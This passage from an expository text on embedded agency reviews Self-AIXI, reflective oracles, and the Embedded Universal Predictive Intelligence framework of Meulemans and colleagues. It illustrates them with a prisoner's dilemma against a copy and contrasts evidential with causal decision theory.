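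The original analysis assumed that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the class of policies it considers, but didn't construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues show that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form one. They find it hard to justify assuming that separate players share an oracle, but think it sensible for a single agent to use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment. Their theorem establishes that the agent's self-model includes its own policy, but showing that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI requires a further condition that nobody has verified for any specific pair of classes.

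Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, replace the two mixtures with one. Their agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which specifies both the agent's actions and everything it observes. An agent's actions can then be evidence about the rest of the world. For example, if an agent thinks that another was built from the same model, its own choice is evidence about the other's.

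This matters in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. With the same payoffs as before (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 if only one defects), an agent will defect if it treats the copy's move as independent of its own. If it instead assigns probability q to the copy making the same choice, it expects 2q points from cooperating and 3 − 2q from defecting, so it cooperates when q is above 3/4.

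Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities if its hypothesis class contains the true universe, even if the other agents keep learning and changing. They use reflective oracles to build a class that meets this condition and includes all computable universes. With Solomonoff's prior, the agent expects some similarity between itself and its surroundings from the start, because a universe that uses similar programs for several agents has a shorter description.

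To choose an action, the agent needs a decision theory as well as predictions. Meulemans and colleagues adopt evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. A causal decision theorist could accept the same value of q and still defect, reasoning that the agent's choice doesn't affect what the copy does.

The agents' behaviour also converges only to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best according to its own beliefs. This seems to allow two copies to defect forever, each convinced that the other would defect regardless of its own choice. Their predictions of what happens would be correct in every round, but neither would ever cooperate and find out whether the other would have done the same.
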